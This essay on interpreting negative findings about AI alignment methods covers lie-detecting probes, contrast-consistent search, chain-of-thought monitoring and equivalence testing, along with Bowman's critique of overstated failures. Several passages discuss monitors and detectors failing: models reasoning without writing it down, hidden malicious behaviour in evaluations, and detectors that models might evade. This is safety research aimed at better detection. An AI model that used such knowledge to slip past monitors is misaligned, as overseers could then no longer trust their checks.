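# Stating the scope of negative findings about AI alignment methods

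## What a negative finding about a safety method can and cannot show

Many methods for training AI models to behave well, or for checking whether they do, turn out to work less well than people had believed when other researchers test them. A negative finding shows that a method fails, or does less than claimed, under stated conditions. These conditions, which make up the finding's scope, are the models, data, tasks and measures the researchers used and the version of the method they tried. For example, if a lie detector for language models misses most of the lies that one model tells on one set of questions, that is important for its users to know, but it doesn't show how the detector would do on a different model or after training on better examples.

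People can easily leave out the test conditions when they pass a result on. Some retell it as "the method does not work", which is inflation, or reading a negative finding as covering more than anyone tested. Others commit the error of dismissal, setting the finding aside without changing the claims it bears on. (The AI researcher Samuel Bowman uses "underclaiming" for a close relative of inflation, the habit of overstating the failures of language systems.) Inflation can also lead to dismissal. A single success refutes "it does not work", and that refutation can then seem like a reason to ignore the narrower result, even though it is still true.

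### The methods and why people rely on them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them through a stack of layers to produce the next word. Several safety methods read these activations directly. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. A probe takes little compute to run and doesn't rely on what the model says about itself, which matters if the worry is that the model lies. Training a probe requires labelled examples of the property.

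Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to work without the labels. An SAE is a network that represents activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that a person can interpret each one. An auditor could then find a feature for deception, for example, without having known to look for it. Researchers in a fellows programme at Anthropic still described SAEs as "a valuable tool" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

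Lens methods translate a model's intermediate activations into words from its vocabulary. The older logit lens applies the step that normally converts the last layer into a next word to an earlier layer, which works only to the extent that both layers encode information in the same way. Anthropic researchers introduced a corrected version, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They estimated how a small change in an activation shifts the model's later output, averaged this over a thousand prompts, and used the average to translate activations into words. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the readout during safety evaluations, and suppressing the corresponding activations could bring out malicious behaviour that had stayed hidden, so the method would be useful to auditors if it works.

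Reading a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, requires no special tools. Developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions, on the assumption that the text at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer. That assumption is becoming less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has grown more concerned about models reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. As written reasoning reveals less, developers have to rely more on methods that read activations, so it becomes more important to judge those methods accurately.

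In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that those people, or a second model of their preferences, rate highly. RLHF helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests. Its weakness is that raters can reward only what looks good to them.

### Four things a poor result might mean

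Many of the disputes about these methods concern detectors, which researchers usually evaluate by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector systematically scores honest answers higher than deceptive ones. There is no general rule for what counts as a good AUROC. In *Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial for memory researchers, Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025) suggest that an interviewing technique that takes expensive training might need 0.80 to be worth adopting, while a simple instruction to witnesses might be worth giving at 0.60.

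The strongest negative claim about a detector is that it has no signal, meaning that it does no better than chance, or too little better to matter. An uncertainty interval from 0.40 to 0.60 is not enough to support this claim, because it includes both chance (0.5) and values at which the detector would have some use. In a very large test, even a trivial effect produces an interval that excludes 0.5. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, is that large, with more than 11,000 paired trials. It therefore estimates how far from 0.5 the true value could plausibly lie.

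A different complaint is that the method has not been shown to beat a baseline, a simpler technique that it must outperform to be worth using. A detector can have a strong signal and still face this complaint if counting suspicious words works about as well. The complaint describes only the evidence so far, which a bigger test might change.

A conclusion that any advantage is too small to matter is about the method itself. Supporting it requires an estimate of the effect size (how large the difference is, not whether a test detected one), a judgement about the smallest difference worth having, and data precise enough to rule out anything larger.

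Finally, a method may fail outside the tested conditions even if its results within them are excellent, and more data from those conditions will not settle whether it does. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks. Drawing more test items from the same source reduces the noise in a comparison, but only further benchmarks, or an explicit model of how benchmarks come about, can show how much the result depended on the choice of source.

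The same gap arises when generalizing a failure from one model to others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the study of models' inner workings still lacks clear principles for when a finding about one model should hold for another. He studied a simple component, the attention heads that look back at the previous word or word fragment, in four sizes of one model family, with nine training runs per size that differed in their random starting point. The heads emerged after roughly a thousand training steps in all the models, but their location in the network varied much more than their timing. So even between near-identical models, a finding can carry over in one respect and not in another, and a critic who has tested a probe on one model should be cautious about extending the result to others.

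### Why a missing difference is not evidence of equality

Critics' most common mistake is to treat "no shown advantage" as "no advantage". In statistics, this means reading a non-significant result as evidence that two methods are equal. An ordinary significance test assumes that the methods are equal, and its p-value measures how surprising the data would be if they were. By convention, a difference is called non-significant if p is above 0.05. This can happen because the methods really are close, or because the test was too small or too noisy to tell them apart. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) stresses that the p-value alone does not distinguish the two cases.

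Scientists often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant result treated it as the absence of an effect, and that only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. Their count is strict, since it treats soft wording such as "the groups were similar" as an error, and earlier studies with narrower methods found 38%, 63% and 72%. Perhaps more tellingly, none of the 599 articles stated the smallest effect that would have mattered. In machine learning, the same mistake appears in claims that methods are "on par", which Knopov and Shvai note are often based on two or three training runs per method.

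An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the data, the researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter to them. Write Δ for the true difference and δ for the margin. A significance test starts from Δ = 0 and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from |Δ| ≥ δ, the assumption that the methods differ by a meaningful amount, and looks for evidence against that. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference of δ or more in favour of the first method and one to reject the same in favour of the second. Both must succeed. At the 5% level this comes to a simple rule: the 90% interval for the difference must lie wholly inside the margin. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in its own tail.)

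In one psychology study, for example, people exposed to organic food made much harsher moral judgements, but each group had just 21 people. A replication with 184 people found no significant effect. The replicators also set a margin of 0.384 points on a seven-point scale, based on what the original study could have detected. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, finds that both one-sided tests against this margin are significant, the weaker at p = 0.004. The replication therefore rules out effects larger than 0.384 points, including one of the size first reported, but does not rule out a small effect.

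Two non-significant results can deserve quite different descriptions. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reports two experiments that found no significant effect of a source's authority on mock jurors. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, one experiment established equivalence (p = 0.003). The other narrowly missed (p = 0.051), and the paper describes it as inconclusive. These conclusions also depend on the margin. The experiment that established equivalence would have failed to do so at 0.10, and the inconclusive one would have succeeded at 0.25.

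This is why researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, they can choose one that gives the conclusion they want. They should also have a reason for their choice. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares linear probes with small neural-network probes across ten models, sets its margin at 0.03 because that is twice a tolerance of 0.015 already measured for another purpose. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin its data would support. That seems the better practice when readers will use a finding for different purposes, though they still have to decide whether that margin is tight enough for theirs.

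Establishing equivalence also takes many training runs. In an earlier experiment, Knopov had compared two training methods whose AUROCs came out within 0.006 of each other, but a test with a margin of 0.01 did not establish equivalence (p = 0.33) because he had trained each method only twice. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that this design had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, and that even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would have required twelve runs of each.

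### An invented probe

In an invented example, a team trains a probe to flag deceptive answers and tests it on 200 deceptive and 200 honest answers. The probe scores an AUROC of 0.72, while a baseline that only counts certain words in the same answers scores 0.69.

How precise are these scores? For an AUROC of A and n cases of each kind, a standard approximation puts the variance at

[A/(2 − A) + 2A²/(1 + A) − 2A²] / n.

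With A = 0.72 and n = 200, this gives 0.00064. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.025, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side of A) is 0.67 to 0.77. The whole interval is well above 0.5, so the probe does detect a signal on this test.

The baseline's interval, by the same route, is 0.64 to 0.74. The two intervals overlap, but that does not settle the comparison, because both methods scored the same 400 answers. If a batch of answers happens to be easy, both scores rise together, and the difference between them moves less than either one. Suppose that the correlation between the two estimates is 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then

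√(0.0253² + 0.0263² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.0253 × 0.0263) ≈ 0.026.

The difference of 0.03 has a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.08. This includes zero, so the team has not shown that the probe outperforms counting words. Suppose the team had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.05 would not justify running a probe. The 90% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.07, which extends past 0.05, so the team has not shown that the two methods are equivalent within that margin either. The data support equivalence only within a margin of about 0.07 or more.

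More cases would change what the team could write, even if both scores stayed exactly where they were:

| Cases of each kind | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.02 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.07 | Neither an advantage nor equality within the margin |
| 600 | 0.001 to 0.059 | 0.005 to 0.055 | The probe is better, possibly by enough to matter |
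| 1,000 | 0.007 to 0.053 | 0.011 to 0.049 | The probe is better, by too little to matter |

The bottom row is the worst result for the probe, even though it shows a statistically significant difference in the probe's favor. A reader who checked only whether p was below 0.05 would draw the opposite conclusion.

Finding no difference between two detectors on a few hundred cases is weak evidence that they perform equally well. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many patients medical researchers would need to distinguish a test with an AUC of 0.80 from a better one, assuming continuous scores and a correlation of 0.5 between the tests. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 0.84, they need 517 patients with the disease and 517 without. For an improvement half as large, to 0.82, they need 2,092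 of each, about four times as many.

All the intervals in the example account only for chance in which answers ended up in the test. They do not account for retraining the probe from a different random start, which could shift its score. They also do not cover other models or other kinds of deception, so the team has no evidence about whether the probe fails there.

### What each error costs

Inflating this result to "probes are no better than counting words" would probably lead people to abandon a useful tool. It would ignore the residual signal, which is whatever a criticised method still detects or achieves even if the criticism is right. Here that is the gap between 0.72 and 0.5, which might be enough to decide which transcripts a human reviewer reads first. The probe and the word count might also make different mistakes, in which case combining them could work better than using either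 alone. The team's comparison does not test this, or what happens if a model stops using the telltale words, which would hurt the word count more directly than the probe.

If people instead dismiss a negative finding, they may go on trusting a method that doesn't work. Suppose a developer cites the 0.72, ignores the rest, and uses the probe as the only check on a model's honesty. If the scores of deceptive and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raises a false alarm on 5% of honest answers catches only about 21% of deceptive ones.

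A non-significant difference can be used to dismiss a problem as easily as to overstate a finding. Suppose a monitor scores 0.72 before a model update and 0.69 afterwards, with the same number of cases and the same correlation. The developer can truthfully report "no significant drop in detection", even though the interval allows for a drop of 0.08. Dismissing a problem this way may be the more dangerous misuse in safety work, because a small test that fails to find a problem is also easier to run than a large one.

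Caution about a negative finding can also do harm. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions*, an article on a medical literature with many null results, notes that when researchers rightly call their evidence inconclusive but the treatment in fact does nothing, people may keep spending time and money looking for an effect that does not exist. Similarly, if a safety method is useless, a critic who says only "we could not show an advantage" lets people keep using it. Where the data can support an equivalence claim, the critic should make it.

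Which error is worse depends on how the method is used. If the probe is the last check before a company releases a model, dismissing the negative finding is worse, because nothing else will catch what the probe misses. If the probe is one early research idea among many, concluding too soon that it does not work may do more harm, because nobody will then collect the thousand cases needed to settle the question.

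Authors can try to prevent the misreadings by publishing a list or table of non-claims, statements that they say their evidence does not support. The evaluation organisation METR included such a table with its trial of how AI tools affect programmers' productivity. The team with the invented probe could state that its results do not show that the probe and the word count are equally good, that probes in general cannot detect deception, or that a probe with an AUROC of 0.72 is safe to rely on alone.

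## Bowman's warning about overstated failures of language systems

In October 2021 Samuel Bowman, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP) at New York University, posted a position paper called *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, and he published the final version at the ACL conference in 2022 as *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. Bowman thought that his field had learned to challenge exaggerated claims about what language systems can do, but not exaggerated claims about what they can't. Potts (2023) interviewed him about the paper in *Podcast episode*, and Bowman recalled colleagues saying outright that it was excusable, or even desirable, to understate a system's abilities.

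The systems Bowman discussed are now out of date. The oldest could answer a question only by copying a phrase from a paragraph, whereas the models of 2026 write software and work through long tasks as agents.

### A 2017 test and its later citations

Bowman's main example is a negative finding that was sound when it came out. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether systems that did well on SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, understood the text or only matched keywords. Their program took a question, swapped some of its words for antonyms or similar names, invented a wrong answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."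 Crowdworkers fixed the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The program then added the sentence to the end of the paragraph.

In the main version of the test, AddSent, the program tried up to five such sentences on each model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score (which gives partial credit for overlapping words) fell from 75% to 36%. In a milder version, AddOneSent, the program picked one sentence at random without testing it on the model. No model scored above 56% on this version, while people scored 89%, about three points less than on the original paragraphs.

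Jia and Liang's claim that no published open-source model was robust to the added sentences applied to the models of 2017. The next year Google released BERT, which learned from a large body of general text before being trained on a particular task, an approach that changed the field. Bowman took scores for newer models from *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020), which tested BERT and a later model, XLNet, on the same kind of questions. The table compares the F1 scores of BERT and XLNet with those of two of the 2017 models.

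| Model | Year | Original questions | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| Mnemonic Reader (single) | 2017 | 79 | 47 | 56 |
| BERT-base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Bowman concluded that progress through 2019 had halved error rates. This is true if the baseline is ReasoNet, the best of the sixteen models on the original questions. If the baseline is Mnemonic Reader, which handled the added sentences best, the error on AddSent fell by about 42%. The comparison may also make the newer models look better than they are. Jia and Liang scored 1,000 questions and kept only the worst variant of each, while Zhou and colleagues list 3,560 questions in their AddSent set and so may have scored the variants separately. In any case, the weakness had shrunk a good deal but remained, since XLNet still lost 20 points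 when a misleading sentence was added.

Later papers often didn't say which models had failed. Bowman's most prominent example is Linzen (2020), *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, which cites Jia and Liang for the claim that the behaviour of "current deep learning systems" on unfamiliar kinds of data is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". None of Jia and Liang's sixteen models was current by 2020. But Linzen also cited a 2019 study, omitted from Bowman's quotation, in which BERT was likely to conclude from "the detective followed the suspect" that the suspect followed the detective. Linzen's claim therefore had better support than Bowman's account suggests, but not enough to cover "current systems" in general, since Linzen's own paper reports that a newer model, T5, had just beaten BERT by more than 20 points on a leading benchmark.

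A second example is *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review by Han Xu and colleagues. It reports the fall from 75% to 36% but calls the sixteen models "state-of-art" two years after they were tested and a year after BERT was released. A reader would come away with a false picture of the technology even though every number in the passage is right.

Authors could have avoided the problem by rerunning the test. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) did this with BERT-based models and found that the best model's AddSent score came mostly from being better at ordinary questions, not from any special resistance to the added sentences. *Power in Numbers* (2024) still reported that one added sentence halved ELECTRA-Small's score. This is consistent with Bowman's warning because the paper names the small model that failed,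 so readers can judge how far the result extends.

Even careful researchers tend to study old models. Bowman drew a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. Bowman grants that good analysis takes time, but anyone reading the current literature will compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of systems about three years older. The difference in performance can be very large. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could study with nearly the same code, scored 96%.

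### Test sets made of a model's mistakes

Researchers also build test sets by having people write questions for a particular model and keeping only the ones it gets wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models will score badly too, whatever their ability. In his slides for a talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman points out that anyone who occasionally answers a question wrongly or debatably would also get 0% on a test made up of only those questions.

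The human scores in Jia and Liang show a mild form of this effect. People lost 13 points on AddSent, which counted the worst of up to five attempts, but only 3 on AddOneSent. A reader who errs at random on 3% of questions will err at least once in five attempts about 14% of the time, even if nothing misleads them.

Bowman objects to treating the absolute score on such a test as a measure of ability. He found papers that used a low score on one of these sets, called Adversarial NLI, as evidence that language models ignore negation or have difficulty with numerical reasoning, without mentioning how its makers had chosen the questions. He does not object to looking for a model's mistakes, and he told Potts that the number of attempts it takes to trick a model is a useful measure of its robustness. Potts stressed that the public will attack any system a company releases, so developers should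 attack it first.

### Broad statements about what systems cannot do

Bowman's remaining examples concern an argument rather than an experiment. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, because meaning relates language to things outside it and the system never encounters those things. Bowman accepts this conclusion under their definition of meaning. But the argument implies nothing about how well such a system can perform tasks that take place entirely in text. A translation program could have a rich internal model of the world and translate very well without learning meaning in this sense.

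Other papers cited the argument as if it were a test result. One 2020 paper on removing bias from models credits Bender and Koller with finding that models exploit biased patterns instead of understanding their task. A 2021 paper by Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz uses their conclusion to motivate a new training technique, but the technique still trains the model on text alone. If text alone can't teach meaning, any benefit from the technique must come from solving some other problem.

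Claims of the form "models cannot do X" also tend to leave out how the models were tested. Bowman and Potts once disagreed in public about whether language models could handle negation. They eventually worked out that both were right, because the models coped when the negation appeared in a brief, natural story but failed when Potts posed the question the way a semanticist would.

Bowman and Alex Warstadt had argued that a failure is generally less informative than a success, because one success proves that some network can do a task, while a failure might reflect only the present state of the technology. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) rejects this argument because networks often find shortcuts through a test, so an apparent success may not involve the ability in question at all. The objection seems right to apply the same standard to both kinds of claim, since a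 success needs its scope stated as much as a failure does.

### Why it does harm, and what authors should do

Overstating failures harms the field itself, which loses credibility and wastes effort on problems it has already solved. Bowman worries more about the people who run deployed systems. A company that can see its screening software working has little reason to trust researchers who say that such software understands nothing. It may then ignore the same researchers when they warn, correctly, that the software is biased. Bowman also argues that if experts keep insisting that the technology doesn't work, nobody will prepare for the upheaval, or in the worst case the catastrophe, that much more capable systems could bring. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) adds a harm that Bowman does not stress, which is missing the chance to use language models to bring more people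 into democratic debate.

The argument about companies is plausible, but Bowman offers no data on how they react. Potts also described being tempted to overstate failures. When people write to him with unsound plans, comparable to judging job applications with a model trained on film reviews, he feels an urge to tell them that nothing of the kind could work, even if something might. Bowman answered that sound evidence is already enough to condemn such plans, and that he had written the paper for discussion among researchers, not for the press.

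Bowman advises anyone reporting that a model failed a test to state what kind of model it was, whether it is much less capable than the current best, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. An author in Linzen's position could have followed this advice by writing that sixteen systems from 2017 lost about half their score on a test designed to mislead such systems, and that two newer ones lost about a quarter. (Zhou and colleagues had posted the newer scores only a month before Linzen's paper, so it would be harsh to blame Linzen for missing them.) Bowman does not ask for the effect size, which is a gap in the advice. An author could follow it by writing "XLNet is fooled too" and still hide most of the improvement.

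Bowman also wants reviewers to demand as much evidence for negative claims as for positive ones, and he wants tools that make it easy to repeat an old analysis on a new model.

### Resistance to hype, or ordinary incentives?

Bowman presents these errors as a well-meant reaction to hype. When he shared the 2021 draft online, one reader accepted his criticism of the individual papers but disagreed about the cause. The reader argued that academics understate how well existing methods work even in many fields without hype, because this makes a new method look better by comparison and the problem it addresses look unsolved. The reader added that academics are careless with citations, and that few people check a paper once it has become customary to cite it for some point.

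This explains several of the examples better than Bowman's explanation does. *Semantics-aware BERT for Language Understanding* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an improved model. Bowman lists it among the papers that misused the 2017 result, but it would be odd to play down language systems to dampen enthusiasm while announcing a better one. Jang and Lukasiewicz were also promoting a fix. The review by Xu and colleagues covers attacks on many kinds of system and looks like careless copying. Resistance to hype fits best where authors were openly criticising the excitement about language models, as Bender and colleagues were in a 2021 paper that Bowman also faults. Linzen falls somewhere in between, since he was recommending a new way of evaluating models rather than promoting a model.

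Bowman largely agreed. He replied that an earlier draft had discussed such motives, and that he had chosen the kinder explanation partly to avoid losing the readers he was criticising, though he conceded that it was sometimes too kind to be believable. He added that a growing share of NLP research analyses models instead of building them, which weakens the incentive to disparage a competitor. The remedy depends on the cause. An appeal like Bowman's might persuade authors who are overcorrecting for hype, but authors who gain from a weak baseline probably need a reviewer who asks which model failed and when.

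### From capabilities to safety methods

Bowman's group soon had a negative finding of its own, about debate. In this method, two advisers argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and researchers hope it could let people supervise very capable AI systems. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), including Bowman, specified both the version of the method and the task in their title, *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Some of the same researchers later ran longer debates with judges who could not skim the text, and the judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% with a single adviser. This later result is consistent with the 2022 title, but it would have contradicted a broader claim that debate does not work.

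Most of Bowman's advice applies without change to negative findings about alignment methods. A critic of a probe should name the model, the version of the probe and the purpose of the test. A critic who is also proposing a replacement has the usual incentive to choose a weak version of the original. Bowman's argument about credibility also applies, and it gives another reason that readers may dismiss overstated findings.

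Overstating the failures of a language system makes it look less powerful than it is, so people may relax. It is much less clear that overstating the failures of a safety method always makes people complacent, because it makes AI systems look less controllable than they are. A developer might respond by delaying a release or by throwing away a useful safeguard.

An old report that a model cannot do something probably exaggerates the present problem, because newer models usually do better on the tests that older ones failed. An old report that a monitor failed could instead understate today's risk. A safety method does not improve merely because the model it monitors does, and it may get worse, as when models learn to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Old successes therefore need repeating as much as old failures do.

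A test designed to cause failure is often the right one for a safety method. Jia and Liang remarked that for a task such as spam detection, resisting attack may be a goal in itself. The same is true of a lie detector for a model that might be trying to evade it. A score of zero on examples selected because the detector missed them does not measure how often it fails, but those examples may be enough to rule it out as the only safeguard.

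## Probes meant to detect truth and deception

Most proposed lie detectors for language models are probes. To build one, researchers typically run a model on several thousand statements that they have labelled true or false, and save the activations from one layer at the end of each statement. (These models process text from left to right, so only the last position can reflect the whole statement.) A linear probe turns each list of activations x into a number between 0 and 1:

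p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b, until p is close to 1 for statements labelled true and close to 0 for the others.

A probe that does well on new statements can predict their labels from the model's activations, but the model may not use the same information when it writes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them or trade on them. To show that a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers need a further experiment, such as altering the activations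 that carry it and checking whether the output changes.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An accurate probe may also have learned the task itself, using little information from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this possibility on probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For instance, "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

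A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Hewitt and Liang recommended caution about powerful probes but did not reject them, because on a harder grammatical task the networks stayed more accurate than the simpler probes even after tuning for selectivity. Many researchers still prefer linear probes because, as Lee and Kondor (2026) note in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a linear probe is hard to mistake for a network that solves the task itself.

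Selectivity can also correct a negative finding. A linear probe for parts of speech was barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained network (96.6% against 96.3%), but its selectivity was higher on ELMo's layer (31.4 against 20.6). The probe on the untrained network was therefore probably relying more on memorized words, so the similar accuracies don't show that ELMo's layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

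*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy is therefore pure memorization, which makes the task unlike most of language.

For lie detection, a bigger limitation is that a probe can have high selectivity by detecting something that only correlates with truth. If all the true statements in a dataset are also widely believed, a probe that detects popular beliefs will have high accuracy and selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

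Researchers can rule out a particular correlate by designing a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an internal state copied from a chain of thought will lead a model to the right answer. Success depends partly on how early in the chain the state occurs, so one control shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they detect more than position.

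### Contrast-consistent search

People can't reliably label statements as true or false when the model contains information they lack. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train a truth probe without labels. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

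CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. It adds "Yes" to each question to make a text x⁺ and "No" to make a text x⁻, and it records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two groups is the final word, so CCS subtracts each group's average activations to remove it. It then trains a probe p to minimize this loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

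The consistency loss, before the plus sign, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every text. The confidence loss, after the plus sign, discourages this by squaring the smaller probability. It is 0.25 for a pair of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. A probe trained on the confidence loss alone could assign 0 to both texts, but the consistency loss for that pair is 1. Neither loss depends on whether an answer is correct.

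The probe scores each question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "yes", so Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure, which cannot fall below 50%.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for favouring one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of these averages because it had already trained on most of the datasets. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Only UnifiedQA was much affected. Its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is suggestive, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may simply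 have confused the model.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on models that lie, and they expected it to work only when a model actively evaluates whether its input is true. But their argument for the method was that few other features in a language model were likely to be consistent in the way that truth is, and the critics disputed that claim.

### Arbitrary features with a perfect score

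Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss cannot distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks any other yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could have p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, where h is 1 if the question contains the letter z and 0 if not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, the best possible score, even though the probe's verdict is h and depends only on whether the question contains a z.

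A second theorem covers real probes, which give probabilities between 0 and 1. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each probability p with 1 − p on those questions flips the probe's verdicts on them but leaves its loss unchanged. This holds for a symmetrical version of the loss that Farquhar and colleagues used to correct a bias in the original. Flipping the right questions can therefore turn a truth detector into a detector of any property with the same loss.

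Farquhar and colleagues say that these theorems prove only that such probes exist. The probes may not be linear, and training may not find them. Experiments are needed to determine whether CCS fails in practice.

The researchers tested CCS on three language models, along with two simpler unsupervised methods that group the activations by their largest differences. On ordinary prompts, all the methods were good at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review, and accuracy at telling positive from negative fell to 50%. The two simpler methods now separated the reviews by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

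A more realistic version added a line giving the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, Alice disliked capitalism and always misclassified texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes copied her mistakes, but the other methods mostly stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues add that even the probes that matched Alice's stated opinion may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, rather than what she believed.

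A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues say in their abstract that existing unsupervised methods "do not discover knowledge". Their experiments better support a weaker claim from later in the paper, that such methods can find something else when it is more prominent.

### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS and a supervised method on one model, LLaMA 30b. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had developed the supervised method, training small neural networks (not linear probes) on statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." About half of these were true, so guessing would score roughly 50%.

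| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy across three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics, no added negations | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, plus negated company statements | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other topics | 72–77% |
| Negated company statements | Other topics, no added negations | 43–56% |
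| Negated company statements | All topics, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

The probes had clearly learned something other than truth. They were also not simply ignoring the word "not", since a probe that did so would have scored about 18% on the negated facts. Adding negations to the training data helped less than one might expect, but for the scientific facts this meant adding only 550 negated sentences to about 16,000 others.

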